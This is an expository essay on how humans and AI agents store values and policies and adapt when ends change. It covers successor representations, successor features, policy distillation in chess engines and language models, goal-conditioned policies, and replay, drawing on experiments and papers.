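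The participants adapted to both changes, but significantly better when the payments had moved. This result rules out a pure planner, a pure cache and any mixture of the two. It also rules out an agent that uses only a basic successor representation, because such an agent would not have adapted to the new transitions at all. Momennejad and colleagues proposed that people combine a successor representation with some use of a model.

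People might instead be planners who learn new rewards quickly and new transitions slowly. They would then also do better when the rewards changed than when the transitions did, without using a successor representation.

Policy revaluation can separate these explanations. In another experiment, participants chose their own way through the states, so they learned to avoid the unrewarding ones. The researchers then put a reward in a state that a sensible participant would have avoided. Only a reward had changed, so a planner who learns rewards quickly should do as well as after ordinary reward revaluation, when the payments change places. A successor agent should do badly, because its entry for the avoided state is close to 0. The participants did significantly worse than after ordinary reward revaluation and about as badly as after transition revaluation, a result that planning with two learning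 speeds can't explain.

The result doesn't rule out every planner, because one that saved effort by assuming it would make its usual choices later on the route would also miss the new reward. But such a planner would share the successor representation's main weakness, so the result is still evidence that people reuse something they stored earlier.

### Why people partly adapt to new transitions

Replay, which Momennejad and colleagues suggested, is one of two main explanations for the participants' partial success with new transitions. Between choices, the agent rehearses remembered transitions and uses them to update its rows.

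Geerts and colleagues showed that an agent using Kalman temporal-difference learning could adapt to new transitions without replay. Besides each entry in the matrix, the agent stores how uncertain it is about that entry and how much its errors in any two entries vary together (their covariance). In the first phase, state 1 always leads to state 3, so the agent's predictions for the two states become linked. When it later sees state 3 lead to state 6, it raises the entry for state 6 in state 3's row and, by a smaller amount, in state 1's row. In simulations of the experiment, this agent partly adapted to the new transitions, as people did.

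The replay explanation requires a store of past experiences and enough rehearsals for new information to reach the early states. The Kalman method can pass that information back in a single update, but it has to store n² × n² covariances for n states, which is 1,296 numbers for the six states of the experiment and a trillion for a thousand states. Carvalho and colleagues consider the Kalman account more parsimonious because it needs no simulated experience.

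The two accounts pose the same problem for the derivation clause. In both, the agent corrects its stored row before the final choice, then chooses only by multiplying a stored prediction by a reward. So a person who chooses correctly after the transitions change may not have worked out the route at that moment. Failing a transition test is good evidence that someone relied on a stored link, but passing one is weaker evidence that they derived the route when they chose.

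### A larger retest

In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) ran a longer version of the task online with 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers. Participants moved through ten states, either in a virtual apartment, where they collected cash, or in a virtual bar, where they collected drinks. They made 24 learning trips, then nine partial trips that began midway and revealed a change, and then five test choices from the starting state without feedback. Each participant went through all three kinds of revaluation, plus a control condition in which the best path stayed the same.

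The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment adapted well when rewards moved but hardly adapted when transitions changed. After a transition change, they switched paths no more often than people in the control condition did by mistake. These results fit a successor representation more clearly than the 2017 results did. But the drinkers did about as well on policy revaluation as on reward revaluation, which a successor representation learned from their own choices doesn't predict.

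| Test | Planner that learns transitions slowly | Successor agent | People, Momennejad and colleagues | People, Musial and colleagues (low-risk, apartment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward revaluation | good | good | good | good |
| Transition revaluation | poor | poor | partial | poor |
| Policy revaluation | good | poor | partial | good |

The planner with two learning speeds, which the earlier experiment had excluded, fits this pattern. Musial and colleagues prefer another explanation, that people stored a successor representation for random choices instead of for their own. They could have learned such a map from the first four learning trips, which forced everyone to take each of the four paths once. In the honey example, an agent with a random-choice map would expect to go from the lamp room to the closet half the time. After its change of taste, going right would be worth 0.405 × 6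 + 0.405 × 20 = 10.53, which is below the true value of 16.2 but high enough to make the agent turn right.

Musial and colleagues have some evidence for this preference. A version of the random-choice map fitted this group's choices better than the planner did, with an average score of 141 against 148 (lower is better), though the difference is modest given standard errors of about 6. People also chose faster after transition revaluation (an average of 529 milliseconds) than after reward revaluation (576) or policy revaluation (596). A planner should not have been faster, because it would have had to search through the changed routes. Musial and colleagues thought of the random-choice map only after seeing the results, and they accept that their data can't exclude the planner. They suggest giving people more experience of the new transitions, which would improve the performance of a slow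 planner but not of a successor agent.

Replay and the Kalman method both predict some success with new transitions, so the near-total failure is a problem for them too. The results may differ from those of 2017 because this task had more states, which makes planning require more computation. In the bar, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers showed a weaker version of the pattern and seemed to rely more on plain cached values. If so, a change in an end could alter the same person's preference in one setting but not in another.

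These experiments also give each person only one or a few chances to show each kind of adaptation. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* notes that such designs describe people on average and reveal little about individuals. It instead uses many trials to measure how each reward affects a person's next choice.

Evidence from navigation also points toward successor representations. Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by de Cothi and colleagues in which rats in a real maze and people in a virtual one looked for a hidden goal while the experimenters blocked different parts of the floor, using 25 layouts with ten trials each. After a change of layout, a simulated planner adapted fastest, a Q-learner slowest, and a successor agent in between. The rats' and people's paths were most like the successor agent's, though the people's also somewhat resembled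 the planner's.

### Successor features: a slot for the current end

A matrix with a row and a column for every state soon becomes too large. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with features, which are properties that many situations can share, such as containing food. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with the weights in a vector w:

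reward = φ · w

φ lists the features present at a given step. The agent stores successor features, written ψ, which are the discounted totals of each feature that it expects after an action. The value of the action is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

With food and water as the two features, ψ is (0.81, 0) for going left and (0, 0.81) for going right. Weights w of (10, 6) give values of 8.1 and 4.86, as before. If thirst changes the weights to (4, 12), the values become 3.24 and 9.72, and the agent turns right. Unlike a Q-learner, an agent with successor features can make this switch the first time it is thirsty. Barreto and colleagues use a similar example of an animal that becomes hungry or thirsty, in which w represents the "taste of the agent".

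The vector w therefore holds the agent's current end. In *Visual Semantic Planning using Deep Successor Representations* (2017), a network adapts to a new task in the same environment by updating only w. But whether reading w amounts to consulting an end depends on the features. Barreto and colleagues note that any reward function fits the formula if one of the features is the reward itself. If the reward were the only feature, ψ for going left would be 8.1 and w would be 1. The agent would still multiply a stored prediction by a weight, but it would in effect be a value learner, and news about the food alone would not change either number.

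They also suggest that a weight could stand for how available something is as well as how desirable it is. This would help with the shopper's problem, because an agent that heard about the earthquake could set its weight for chocolate to 0 and take the keys out of its pocket. But it would then have no reason to order the chocolate pizza either, because it would have recorded a fact about one shop as a loss of interest in chocolate.

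### Choosing among stored policies

Changing w revalues what the agent expects under its old policy, and that policy may be a bad one for the new end. Barreto and colleagues address this with generalized policy improvement. The agent keeps several policies from earlier tasks, each with its own successor features. Given new weights, it computes the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value anywhere in the set:

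chosen action = the a that maximizes [max over i of ψᵢ(s, a) · w]

This can solve the honey problem. Suppose the agent has kept a policy it learned for an earlier task in which honey was the best thing available. Going right is worth 4.86 under its usual policy, which leads to water, and 16.2 under the honey policy, which leads to the closet. The agent uses the larger value, turns right, and goes on to the honey. If it had never stored a policy that visits the closet, the new weight would again have been multiplied by 0.

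Barreto and colleagues prove that if the stored predictions are accurate, the resulting behavior is at least as good from every state as every policy in the set. It can be better than all of them when different policies are best in different states. If the predictions are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε with a discount factor of 0.9. A second theorem gives an upper bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible behavior. This bound grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights the agent has trained on.

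In practice, transfer depends on how far the new task is from earlier ones. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) reports very good policies on new tasks almost immediately, but warns that being able to express a new reward doesn't guarantee a good policy for it. According to *State2vec* (2019), the policy will be far from optimal if all the earlier tasks were very different from the new one. Successor features are still in use, as the main way of transferring skills in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

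Generalized policy improvement adds some computation at the moment of choice, because the agent compares several predicted futures against its current end. But the stored policies, their successor features and the underlying features stay fixed. The method assumes that only the reward changes between tasks. If the rooms' exits change places, the predictions for every stored policy that passes through those rooms are wrong, and comparing them doesn't help.

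People may choose in a similar way. Carvalho and colleagues describe experiments by Tomov and colleagues in which participants navigated a small set of states. The reward weights on different features varied from task to task, and participants saw the current weights before each trip. On one final trip with new weights, they tended to reuse whichever of their practiced policies did better under those weights, even when an unpracticed path would have earned more reward.

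## Distilled and goal-conditioned policies: storing what to do

An agent with stored values or a successor representation still compares its options when it reaches the fork. A policy can skip the comparison and store the choice itself. Designers often make such a policy by distillation, which trains one network, the student, to copy a teacher that is slower or uses more computation.

### From teacher to student

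Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, used networks trained by Q-learning as teachers for ten Atari games. They froze each teacher, let it play, and recorded the images it received and the value it gave to every available action. They then trained a student on this record, which afterwards played without the teacher. The procedure is the same when the teacher is a search program or a model that reasons at length.

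During training, a loss measures how far the student's answers are from the teacher's, and each update makes it smaller. Rusu and colleagues compared three losses. The first rewards the student only for picking the teacher's best action, and the second penalizes squared differences from the teacher's action values. The third turns the teacher's values into probabilities with a softmax and has the student match those. At the fork, the softmax is

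P(left) = e^(Q(left)/τ) / (e^(Q(left)/τ) + e^(Q(right)/τ))

where the temperature τ sets how strongly the probabilities favor the better action. With values of 8.1 and 4.86 and a temperature of 1, the teacher goes left about 96% of the time. The student's loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

loss = sum over actions of P(teacher) × ln(P(teacher) / P(student))

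A student that starts out turning left half the time has a loss of 0.53. The loss falls to 0.03 when it turns left 90% of the time, and to 0 when it matches the teacher's rate.

| The student learns to match | What it stores at the fork |
|---|---|
| the best action | left |
| the action values | 8.1 and 4.86 |
| the probabilities at temperature 1 | left 96%, right 4% |

Only the second student still has values, and it did worst in the four games used for the comparison. On Breakout, it reached 34% of the teacher's score, compared with 95% for the student that matched probabilities. Rusu and colleagues explain that the best action is often only slightly better than the next one, and a squared error gives such small differences little weight. So a designer who cares only about performance has a reason to discard the values.

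### What remains at the fork

The student that matched the probabilities goes left 96% of the time. It stores no value for the food or the key room. Someone who knew the temperature could use the student's two probabilities to calculate the difference between the teacher's values, ln(0.962/0.038), or about 3.24. But values of 103.24 and 100 would have produced the same student, so the values themselves can't be recovered from it.

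If the food becomes worthless, a planner using the same softmax goes left less than 1% of the time, because its values for left and right are now 0 and 4.86. If the rooms' exits change places instead, it goes left about 4% of the time. The student goes left 96% of the time in both cases.

An agent with cached values would also go left at first. But when it ate the spoiled food, it would get 0 where its table had 10, and it could learn from the error. The student stores no prediction about food, so the meal produces no error to learn from. Unless someone trains it again, it will keep turning left just as often, no matter how many bad meals it eats.

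### Search distilled into chess networks

AlphaZero is the best-known case of distilled search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes the same training method in its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero. Before each move in its training games, the program searches possible continuations and counts how often it tries each candidate move. The policy part of its network learns to match these counts, while a separate value part learns to predict who will win.

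In normal play, both programs still search, using the network as a guide. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested them without search. The table gives their Elo ratings from a tournament. A 400-point lead means the stronger player scores about 91%.

| | With search | Value network only | Policy network only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2470 | 1992 | 1777 |
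| Leela Chess Zero | 2858 | 2418 | 2292 |

The policy networks play well without search, but much worse than the full programs. They can choose a move without looking ahead, whereas a player with only a value network has to look one step ahead, as with the state values at the fork.

Ruoss and colleagues also distilled Stockfish, a leading chess engine that relies on search. They used it to evaluate every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one machine, and trained a network to predict the 15.3 billion resulting action values. The largest network reached an Elo rating of 2299 in the tournament, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that generated its training data. Among smaller networks, one trained to predict only Stockfish's best move solved 66% of test puzzles, against 83% for one trained to predict the action values.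 Most of this gap seems to come from the amount of data, since each position supplies one best move but about 30 action values.

In winning positions, the main network sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any of them. The researchers had recorded every forced win as a 100% chance of winning, so checkmate in three moves and checkmate in five looked equally good. To address this, they let Stockfish, which had provided the training evaluations, choose the move when the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%. Stockfish thus supplied the guidance on how to finish the game that the training data lacked.

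*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) questions whether search is a good teacher, because search counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that doesn't search. A sacrifice, for instance, may be strong only if the player can calculate the follow-up. The student also meets different positions from the recorded ones, because a stronger player produced those. Miłosz and colleagues trained Leela's released network further on the results of games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

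The gains are small, but the argument bears on whether a distilled choice is a means just because it was one for the teacher. A move may serve the teacher's end only because of what the teacher can do next, so a student that copies the move perfectly but can't follow it up the same way may be worse off.

### Stored entries and amortized functions

A chess network can't rely on a table of stored moves, as a policy for the fork could with the entry "go left", because almost every game soon reaches a position no one has recorded. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions Ruoss and colleagues used for testing were in their training data.

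A post from the AI safety company Conjecture contrasts amortized optimization with direct optimization, which works out each answer from scratch. In a new situation, the quality of an amortized agent's answer depends on how well its learned function generalizes.

Suppose the student comes to a second fork that neither it nor the teacher has seen. A table would have no entry for it, but a network would still produce a probability, perhaps 90% for going left because the fork looks like the old one, whether or not there is food that way. This complicates the idea that a stored choice is instrumental because someone once derived it from an end. Nobody derived the choice at the second fork. Only the function as a whole has a history of being derived from an end, and its output here is a guess based on similar cases.

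Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how well such guesses work in unfamiliar positions. They trained a network on Stockfish's best moves but removed every position with certain sets of pieces, such as three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same color. The network then solved 54.7% of puzzles with these sets, against 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third at standard chess but fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting places. It generalized the rules much better than it generalized the choice of good moves. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

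They also tried Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every white piece. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde because its objective is checkmate and White has no king to attack. The network could play. It finished last against a version of Stockfish built for such variants, but it won 76 of its 250 games as Black and only 31 of 250 as White.

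The network had no training on Horde, and its input describes the position without stating how to win. Its tendency to capture pieces, which served the old end, also serves Black's new one because captures help in both games. Its play therefore doesn't show that it had adopted the new end.

How well a student generalizes also depends on which situations are in the record. In the two-route example, a teacher that turns left 96% of the time rarely enters the lamp room, so its record has few examples from that room. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) found that students matched their teachers better outside commonly visited states when the students trained on situations they had reached themselves.

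### Instructions distilled into language models

Developers of language models use distillation to make instructions in a prompt unnecessary. The teacher is a model that receives the instructions along with each question, and the student receives only the question. In the version by Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the student writes an answer, and the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) at each point in it. Training then reduces

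loss = average over tokens of [sum over possible tokens of P(student) × ln(P(student) / P(teacher))]

This reverses the direction of the KL divergence used at the fork, so it most heavily penalizes text to which the student assigns high probability and the teacher low probability. After training, the developers remove the instructions.

A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Ye and colleagues distilled one written for medical questions into a small Llama model. Before distillation, the model answered 59.4% of questions correctly without the prompt and 66.4% with it. Afterward, it answered 76.3% correctly without the prompt.

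The student did better than the prompted model, so it probably learned something besides the prompt's contents. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) supports this. In its experiments, distilling generic instructions, such as being brief or decisive, substantially improved performance even though the instructions contained no knowledge about the task. The instructions may have helped by making the teacher's answers less varied. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a model has absorbed what its instructions said.

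A student can also learn some parts of what its teacher does better than others. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a student learned to carry out a teacher's chain of table look-ups in the right format every time, but most of the numbers it retrieved were wrong. Training the same student with the KL divergence in the opposite direction taught it the correct numbers.

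For a model to learn to work without its instructions, they must be removed during training. *P^2O* (2026) reports that a model scored 65.2% on average when training transferred the benefit of its extra prompts to the bare questions, but 55.6% when the prompts stayed in during training and were removed only for the test, because the model had come to rely on reading them. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) offers an intermediate case. It compresses a long prompt into one learned token and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The model still reads that token when it answers, so a developer can remove the instructions by deleting it.

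Suppose a company's prompt tells a model to keep answers short because its customers read them on phones. If the customers move to larger screens, the company can remove the restriction by deleting that line. But once the company has distilled the prompt into the model's weights, the model will keep giving short answers even after the company deletes the line. If the prompt had said only "keep answers short", even the teacher model, which saw the prompt, could not have consulted the reason, because only the company knew it.

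Unlike the student at the fork, a language model may retain the text itself. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a long document about their intended values, and its *Claude's Constitution* describes that document as directly shaping Claude's behavior, though imperfectly. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite much of such a document although it wasn't in the prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training. A model can therefore retain a description of its ends that is no longer in its prompt, but reciting the description doesn't show whether the model consults it when it acts.

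Some researchers keep the principles in the prompt on purpose. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to check a draft answer against the principles it receives and revise the draft if necessary. This training amortizes the skill of applying principles, and because it varies the principles, a developer can change them later without retraining the model.

### Whether a tendency to act is a value

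All the student stores about the fork is a 96% probability of turning left. One reason to call this a value is that it ranks the two paths, and many economists treat a preference as just a consistent pattern of choice.

The agent's tendency to turn left doesn't reveal whether it likes the food, the key room or turning left itself. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) notes that an observer can try to infer an agent's goal from its policy and a model of the world. At a single fork, even a perfect model isn't enough, because all three goals lead to the same turn.

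An observer could learn more by starting the student in other places or blocking the left path. Suppose its training covered such cases, and it reaches the food in all of them, by different actions and around different obstacles. Then "it values the food", unlike "it turns left", would predict what it does in places the observer hasn't checked. That seems a good reason to say the student values the food. The obstacles matter because a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any side, yet few people would say it values the bottom.

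On this view, the value belongs to the whole pattern of choices, not to any single tendency within it. But the pattern would not adjust if the food became worthless, and the student would still find its way around obstacles to reach it.

The teacher's reasons are a weaker justification. A new employee may follow a checklist without knowing the purpose of any step. The checklist's author gave it a purpose, but that doesn't make it the employee's purpose. Similarly, the food explains why the student turns left, even though the student doesn't value the food.

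The runtime test gives a strange result if every tendency counts as a value. The student doesn't consult an end or work out how turning left would serve one, so its tendency to turn left isn't instrumental. If every value must be either a means or an end, the student must value turning left for its own sake. By the same reasoning, a chess network values a knight move for its own sake when it makes one, and a moment later it values a pawn move instead. More plausibly, not every tendency is a value. The test then has nothing to classify at the fork, but a student whose choices all converge on the food is still a harder case.

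### Policies that take the end as an input

A goal-conditioned policy chooses an action based on the current state and a goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes how an agent can learn one. Each training trip has a fixed goal, and each goal has its own reward function. In the two-route example, the agent would practise with "food" as the goal on some trips and "water" on others, and would learn to go left for food and right for water.

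Changing the input then changes the agent's behavior at once. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) presents this as the practical advantage of such policies, because an operator can redirect a robot without retraining it. It adds that this works only for goals covered in training. In one experiment in *DynaGuide* (2025), researchers deliberately gave a robot policy goal images that didn't match its situation, and its average success rate fell below 10%. A method that steered a separate policy using a model that predicted the results of the robot's actions did 5.4 times better.

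The value of the goal doesn't affect which action a goal-conditioned policy chooses. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that such a policy learns to reach any goal it is given, independently of the underlying reward function. If the food's value falls from 10 to 0 while the input remains "food", the policy still goes left.

The route is also fixed, because the agent learned in training that left leads to food. If the rooms' exits are swapped, it still turns left and ends up at the water. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) notes that robot policies closely fitted to their training conditions often fail badly when the physical conditions change. As with hunger and cached values, the exception is that a policy can respond to a new layout if its input shows the layout and its training included similar ones.

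In each row of the table below, the correct choice is now "right".

| Change | Planner | Plain distilled policy | Goal-conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal changes from food to water | right | left | right |
| The food spoils, and the goal input is still "food" | right | left | left |
| The rooms' exits change places, and the goal input is still "food" | right | left | left |

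The plain distilled policy fails in every row, and only more training can correct it. The goal-conditioned policy fails in the last two rows, but someone who learns that the food is spoiled can correct its behavior by changing the input to "water". After the exits are swapped, that person could also enter "water" to get the agent to the food, though the input would then no longer match the agent's destination.

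This exposes another gap in the participation clause. The goal-conditioned policy reads a representation of the food when it acts, and that determines its choice, so it satisfies even the stricter version of the clause. Yet it keeps going to food that is worth nothing, because it reads which outcome to pursue but not how good that outcome is. An agent with successor features also reads the food's worth, so it would turn right. If the clause is meant to capture an agent that acts for the sake of an end, it has to require that the agent, or whatever sets its goal, also read the end's worth.

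The derivation clause is harder to apply, because a goal-conditioned policy may hold more about the world than a few stored routes. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy good enough at many goals made up of several steps must contain a model of its environment. An observer can extract the model by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and noting which one its action favors, since this shows which goal is easier to reach. If n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in the estimated probability P of a transition is at most

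√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, an agent that handles 51 subgoals and has a failure rate of one half gives an estimate of that probability within 0.14 of the true value. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random or can't see the whole state.

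The policy at the fork is too simple for the theorem, which gives no useful bound when n is 1. Even for a more capable agent, the proof shows only that an observer could recover a model from the policy's choices, not that the agent uses that model to work out a route, though researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside some chess networks. The proof also assumes that the world's transitions never change. If the exits changed places after training, the extracted model would still have them in their old positions.

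A stored policy also needs different information than a value function does. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a line of whole numbers that can step up or down. If the agent is at 5, goals at 4 and 6 are equally close and so have the same value, but they require opposite steps. A compressed code that recorded only the distance to the goal would preserve every value exactly but leave the agent unable to choose which way to step. Hyeon and colleagues found the same problem in simulated robots that moved cubes. Policies whose goal codes came from learning values succeeded much less often than those whose codes came from learning actions, even though the value estimates were reliable.

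Their robots have two levels of control. A high-level policy picks a subgoal on the way to the final goal, and a low-level policy takes the actions to reach it. At the fork, the high-level policy might pass down "key room" as the first step toward the food. The low-level policy would head for the room just as it would for the food, because it receives means and ends through the same input. An observer looking only at the low-level policy could not tell that the room was a means. The observer would have to check whether the high-level policy stops choosing the room as a subgoal when the food spoils.

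## How later learning and replay update stored values

After the food spoils, an agent with stored values keeps heading for the key room, but it may eventually stop. If it is still learning, later updates can carry the food's new worth back to the stored value for going left, even though the agent never consults that worth at the fork. An end can therefore control a stored value even if the agent never consults that end when it uses the value to choose.

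### Correcting a value by walking the route

The agent stores 9 for the key room, 8.1 for going left and 4.86 for going right. It has eaten the spoiled food in the pen, so its stored value for the food is already 0. Its learning rate is 0.5. On each trip, it updates the value of going left before the value of the key room, because it goes left before it leaves the key room.

| Trips since the meal in the pen | Key room | Going left | Next choice |
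|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8.1 | left |
| 1 | 4.5 | 8.1 | left |
| 2 | 2.25 | 6.075 | left |
| 3 | 1.125 | 4.05 | right |

The first trip doesn't change the value of going left, because the key room still has its old value of 9 when the agent reaches it, and 0.9 × 9 is the 8.1 the agent expected. The error appears one step later, when the room leads to food worth nothing, and it halves the room's value to 4.5. On the second trip, the value of going left moves halfway from 8.1 toward 0.9 × 4.5, reaching 6.075, and the room's value halves again to 2.25. On the third trip, the value of going left moves halfway toward 0.9 × 2.25, reaching 4.05. This is less than 4.86, the value of going right, so the agent turns right on the fourth trip.

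The agent still chooses by comparing two stored numbers, so by the runtime test going left was never instrumental. Yet the agent stopped going left because the food had lost its value, as one would expect if going left were a means. A planner would have turned right at once, but this agent relied on later learning and made three wasted trips first.

### Correcting it from memory

The agent can avoid even those trips if it learns from remembered ones. The computer scientist Richard Sutton built this idea into a design called Dyna. As Russek and colleagues describe it, a Dyna agent caches values and updates them by the usual rule, but it also makes extra updates between real steps, using sampled transitions and their rewards from either a learned one-step model or stored experience. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) adds that replaying stored experience has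 been crucial to modern deep reinforcement learning because it gets more out of the same data and makes training more stable.

Suppose the agent rests after its meal in the pen and replays its last trip backward, starting with the step from the key room to the food. The first pass lowers the key room's value to 4.5, then moves the value of going left halfway toward 4.05, to 6.075. The second pass lowers them to 2.25 and 4.05. Without taking another step, the agent has now updated its values enough to turn right the next time it stands at the fork. Replaying the trip in its original order would take three passes, as walking it would. *Experience Replay Using Transition Sequences* (2017) replays sequences backward for this reason.

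Replay can also do harm if the memories are out of date. The passes above cover only the two steps that lead to the food. If the agent also replayed an old meal, with its recorded reward of 10, the food's value would rise from 0 back to 5 in the first pass, and the agent would keep going left. An agent that replays from a model that includes the new reward doesn't have this problem.

The amount of replay also affects whether stored values adapt to changes. Russek and colleagues simulated Dyna alongside a variant that uses replay to update a successor representation. Both agents adapted to a new reward, a blocked path and a policy revaluation when they had enough replay. With too little, Dyna failed all three tests, but the variant still adapted to the new reward because it needs no replay to do so.

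An agent with limited time has to choose which memories to replay. A 2024 review of predictive representations by Carvalho and colleagues describes a model by Mattar and Daw that ranks memories by how much an update would improve the agent's choices and how likely the agent is to need it soon. After a surprising reward, the most useful update is to the last action before it, then to the action before that, so replay runs backward. At the start of a trip, when there is little new to learn, places the agent is about to visit rank highest, so replay runs forward. Rats show much the same pattern, with more backward replay after a reward and more forward replay before setting out.

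### Replay in people

Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, scanned the brains of 24 people to look for replay. Participants played thieves who chose between two rooms in a building and then looked for money in the room they had picked. Once the participants had learned the best choice, the researchers changed the payments and let them revisit only the second-stage rooms, with three 30-second rests. A picture of a face marked the starting point and pictures of scenes marked the later stage, or the other way round. A program trained to tell faces from scenes in brain activity could therefore detect when people reactivated the kind of picture that marked the start, although they hadn't seen it since the payments changed.

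The more of this activity people showed while resting, the more they changed their first choice afterward (rank correlation 0.54). In control blocks, where the average payments stayed the same, there was no such relation (−0.13). The activity was strongest in the first rest after a change, when the new payments were most surprising. This fits Dyna well, but it is a correlation across two dozen people. The method also detects only the category of a picture, so it can't show the order of any replay.

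*Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* cites another study whose recordings did show an order, with replay running backward 160 milliseconds after a reward. This replay accompanied learning the value of an action on a path the person had not taken. Surprise is probably only part of what triggers replay. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* models the effect of surprise but lists novelty, expected reward and frequency of experience as other factors.

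Russek and colleagues doubt that replay explains all flexible choice. People can evaluate options they have never tried, for which they have no memories to replay. Rats sometimes hesitate and look both ways at a junction, which researchers take as a sign of planning on the spot, and the brain events that accompany replay are less common when rats do this often.

Updating values by replay raises a problem for the words "when it acts" in the runtime test. A Dyna agent that has had enough time to replay turns right at the fork on the first attempt, as a planner would and for the same reason, but it worked out the answer some minutes earlier. Similarly, a traveler who learns in the evening that her train is cancelled and decides to take the bus still takes it as a means to get to work, even if she boards it the next morning without thinking about why. A defender of the test could extend the moment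 of action to include last night's reasoning or the last bout of replay, but would then need a reason to exclude the training that produced the original 8.1.

### Solving tasks nobody has set yet

Dyna updates values for the task the agent is already doing. In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, Carvalho and colleagues propose that people also store solutions to tasks they could have done but didn't. For example, someone who passes a grocery store while looking for coffee in a new neighborhood might later imagine going to the store instead. In their algorithm, Multitask Preplay, the agent replays a real trip, picks another goal it could have reached, and simulates pursuing that goal from some point along the way. It then uses temporal-difference learning on the simulated steps to update a value function that takes the goal as an input.

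This would help with the honey in the closet behind the lamp room, which the successor agent missed because it never went there. An agent that had once imagined turning off toward the closet would have a stored route when it began to like honey.

Carvalho and colleagues tested the idea in experiments with 100 participants each, who moved through simple mazes to collect objects. In one, participants learned a route that passed near an object they would have to collect later. Before the test, a shortcut opened, so the best path was 55 steps long and the familiar one was 61. Participants still reused part of the old route in a median of 75% of trials. Simulated planners did so in at most 25% of trials, and Multitask Preplay did so in 97.5%. In another experiment, people started moving sooner from a spot on their old route 56 steps from the goal than from an unfamiliar spot 44 steps away. Planning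 the longer path should have taken more time, so they had probably planned at least some of it already.

Participants were also faster when they started at the point where they had to leave the old route, even if nobody had told them during training what they would later have to find. The new part of the path didn't overlap with anything they had practiced. These response times suggest a stored solution, but people may also be slower in an unfamiliar part of a maze because they need a moment to get their bearings. The reuse of the longer route is harder to explain without a stored solution.

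Multitask Preplay also helped artificial agents in Craftax, another simplified Minecraft. As the number of training worlds grew, agents with it did better in 10,000 new worlds than Dyna agents and agents without a model. The simulations gave the agents a perfect model of the world, which a real agent would have to learn.

If people do this, they store some values before they have the ends those values serve. The agent doesn't care for honey when it imagines the trip to the closet, so the stored route comes from a goal the agent only supposed. The route starts to serve an end when the agent's tastes change. Anyone who calls the route instrumental because of its origin would have to count ends the agent didn't yet have.

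### A value function that never stops learning

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the brain makes this kind of correction throughout life. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, he describes the brain as having a world model that comes up with plans and a learned value function that makes them more or less appealing. An innate reward function supplies what he calls primary reward, for example for eating when hungry. In his view, the brain keeps editing the value function to match primary reward. When the value function predicts a reward that doesn't come, the brain changes it so that it stops making that prediction. Byrnes gives the example of a woman who has always loved jazz but is now depressed. She puts on a record, doesn't enjoy it, and turns it off. She has learned not to bother putting one on while she is in this mood.

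The reader objected that people can't choose long-range plans this way, because a simple value function has learned from few such plans succeeding or failing and would estimate their value poorly. The reader chose research projects by asking which one would most reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI, and thought that this explicit reasoning, not the value function, had determined the choice.

Byrnes replied that reasoning and valuing are separate functions. Suppose someone thinks of picking the lock on a cabinet to eat the candy inside. The world model predicts whether the plan will end in candy, and the value function makes candy attractive. Similarly, the world model can predict which project lowers the risk of catastrophe, but something else has to make a lower risk appealing. If Byrnes simply declared that his utility was the share of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons,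 he would feel no urge to increase it.

The reader then imagined a person whose training had rewarded productive thinking. That person's value function might keep favoring such thinking whatever goal it served. Byrnes replied that this assumes training ends before the person starts to act, as it does for many AI systems. In a brain that keeps learning, a habit of thought that stopped bringing primary reward would lose its appeal. The reader accepted this but still held that long-range planning relies mostly on explicit predictions.

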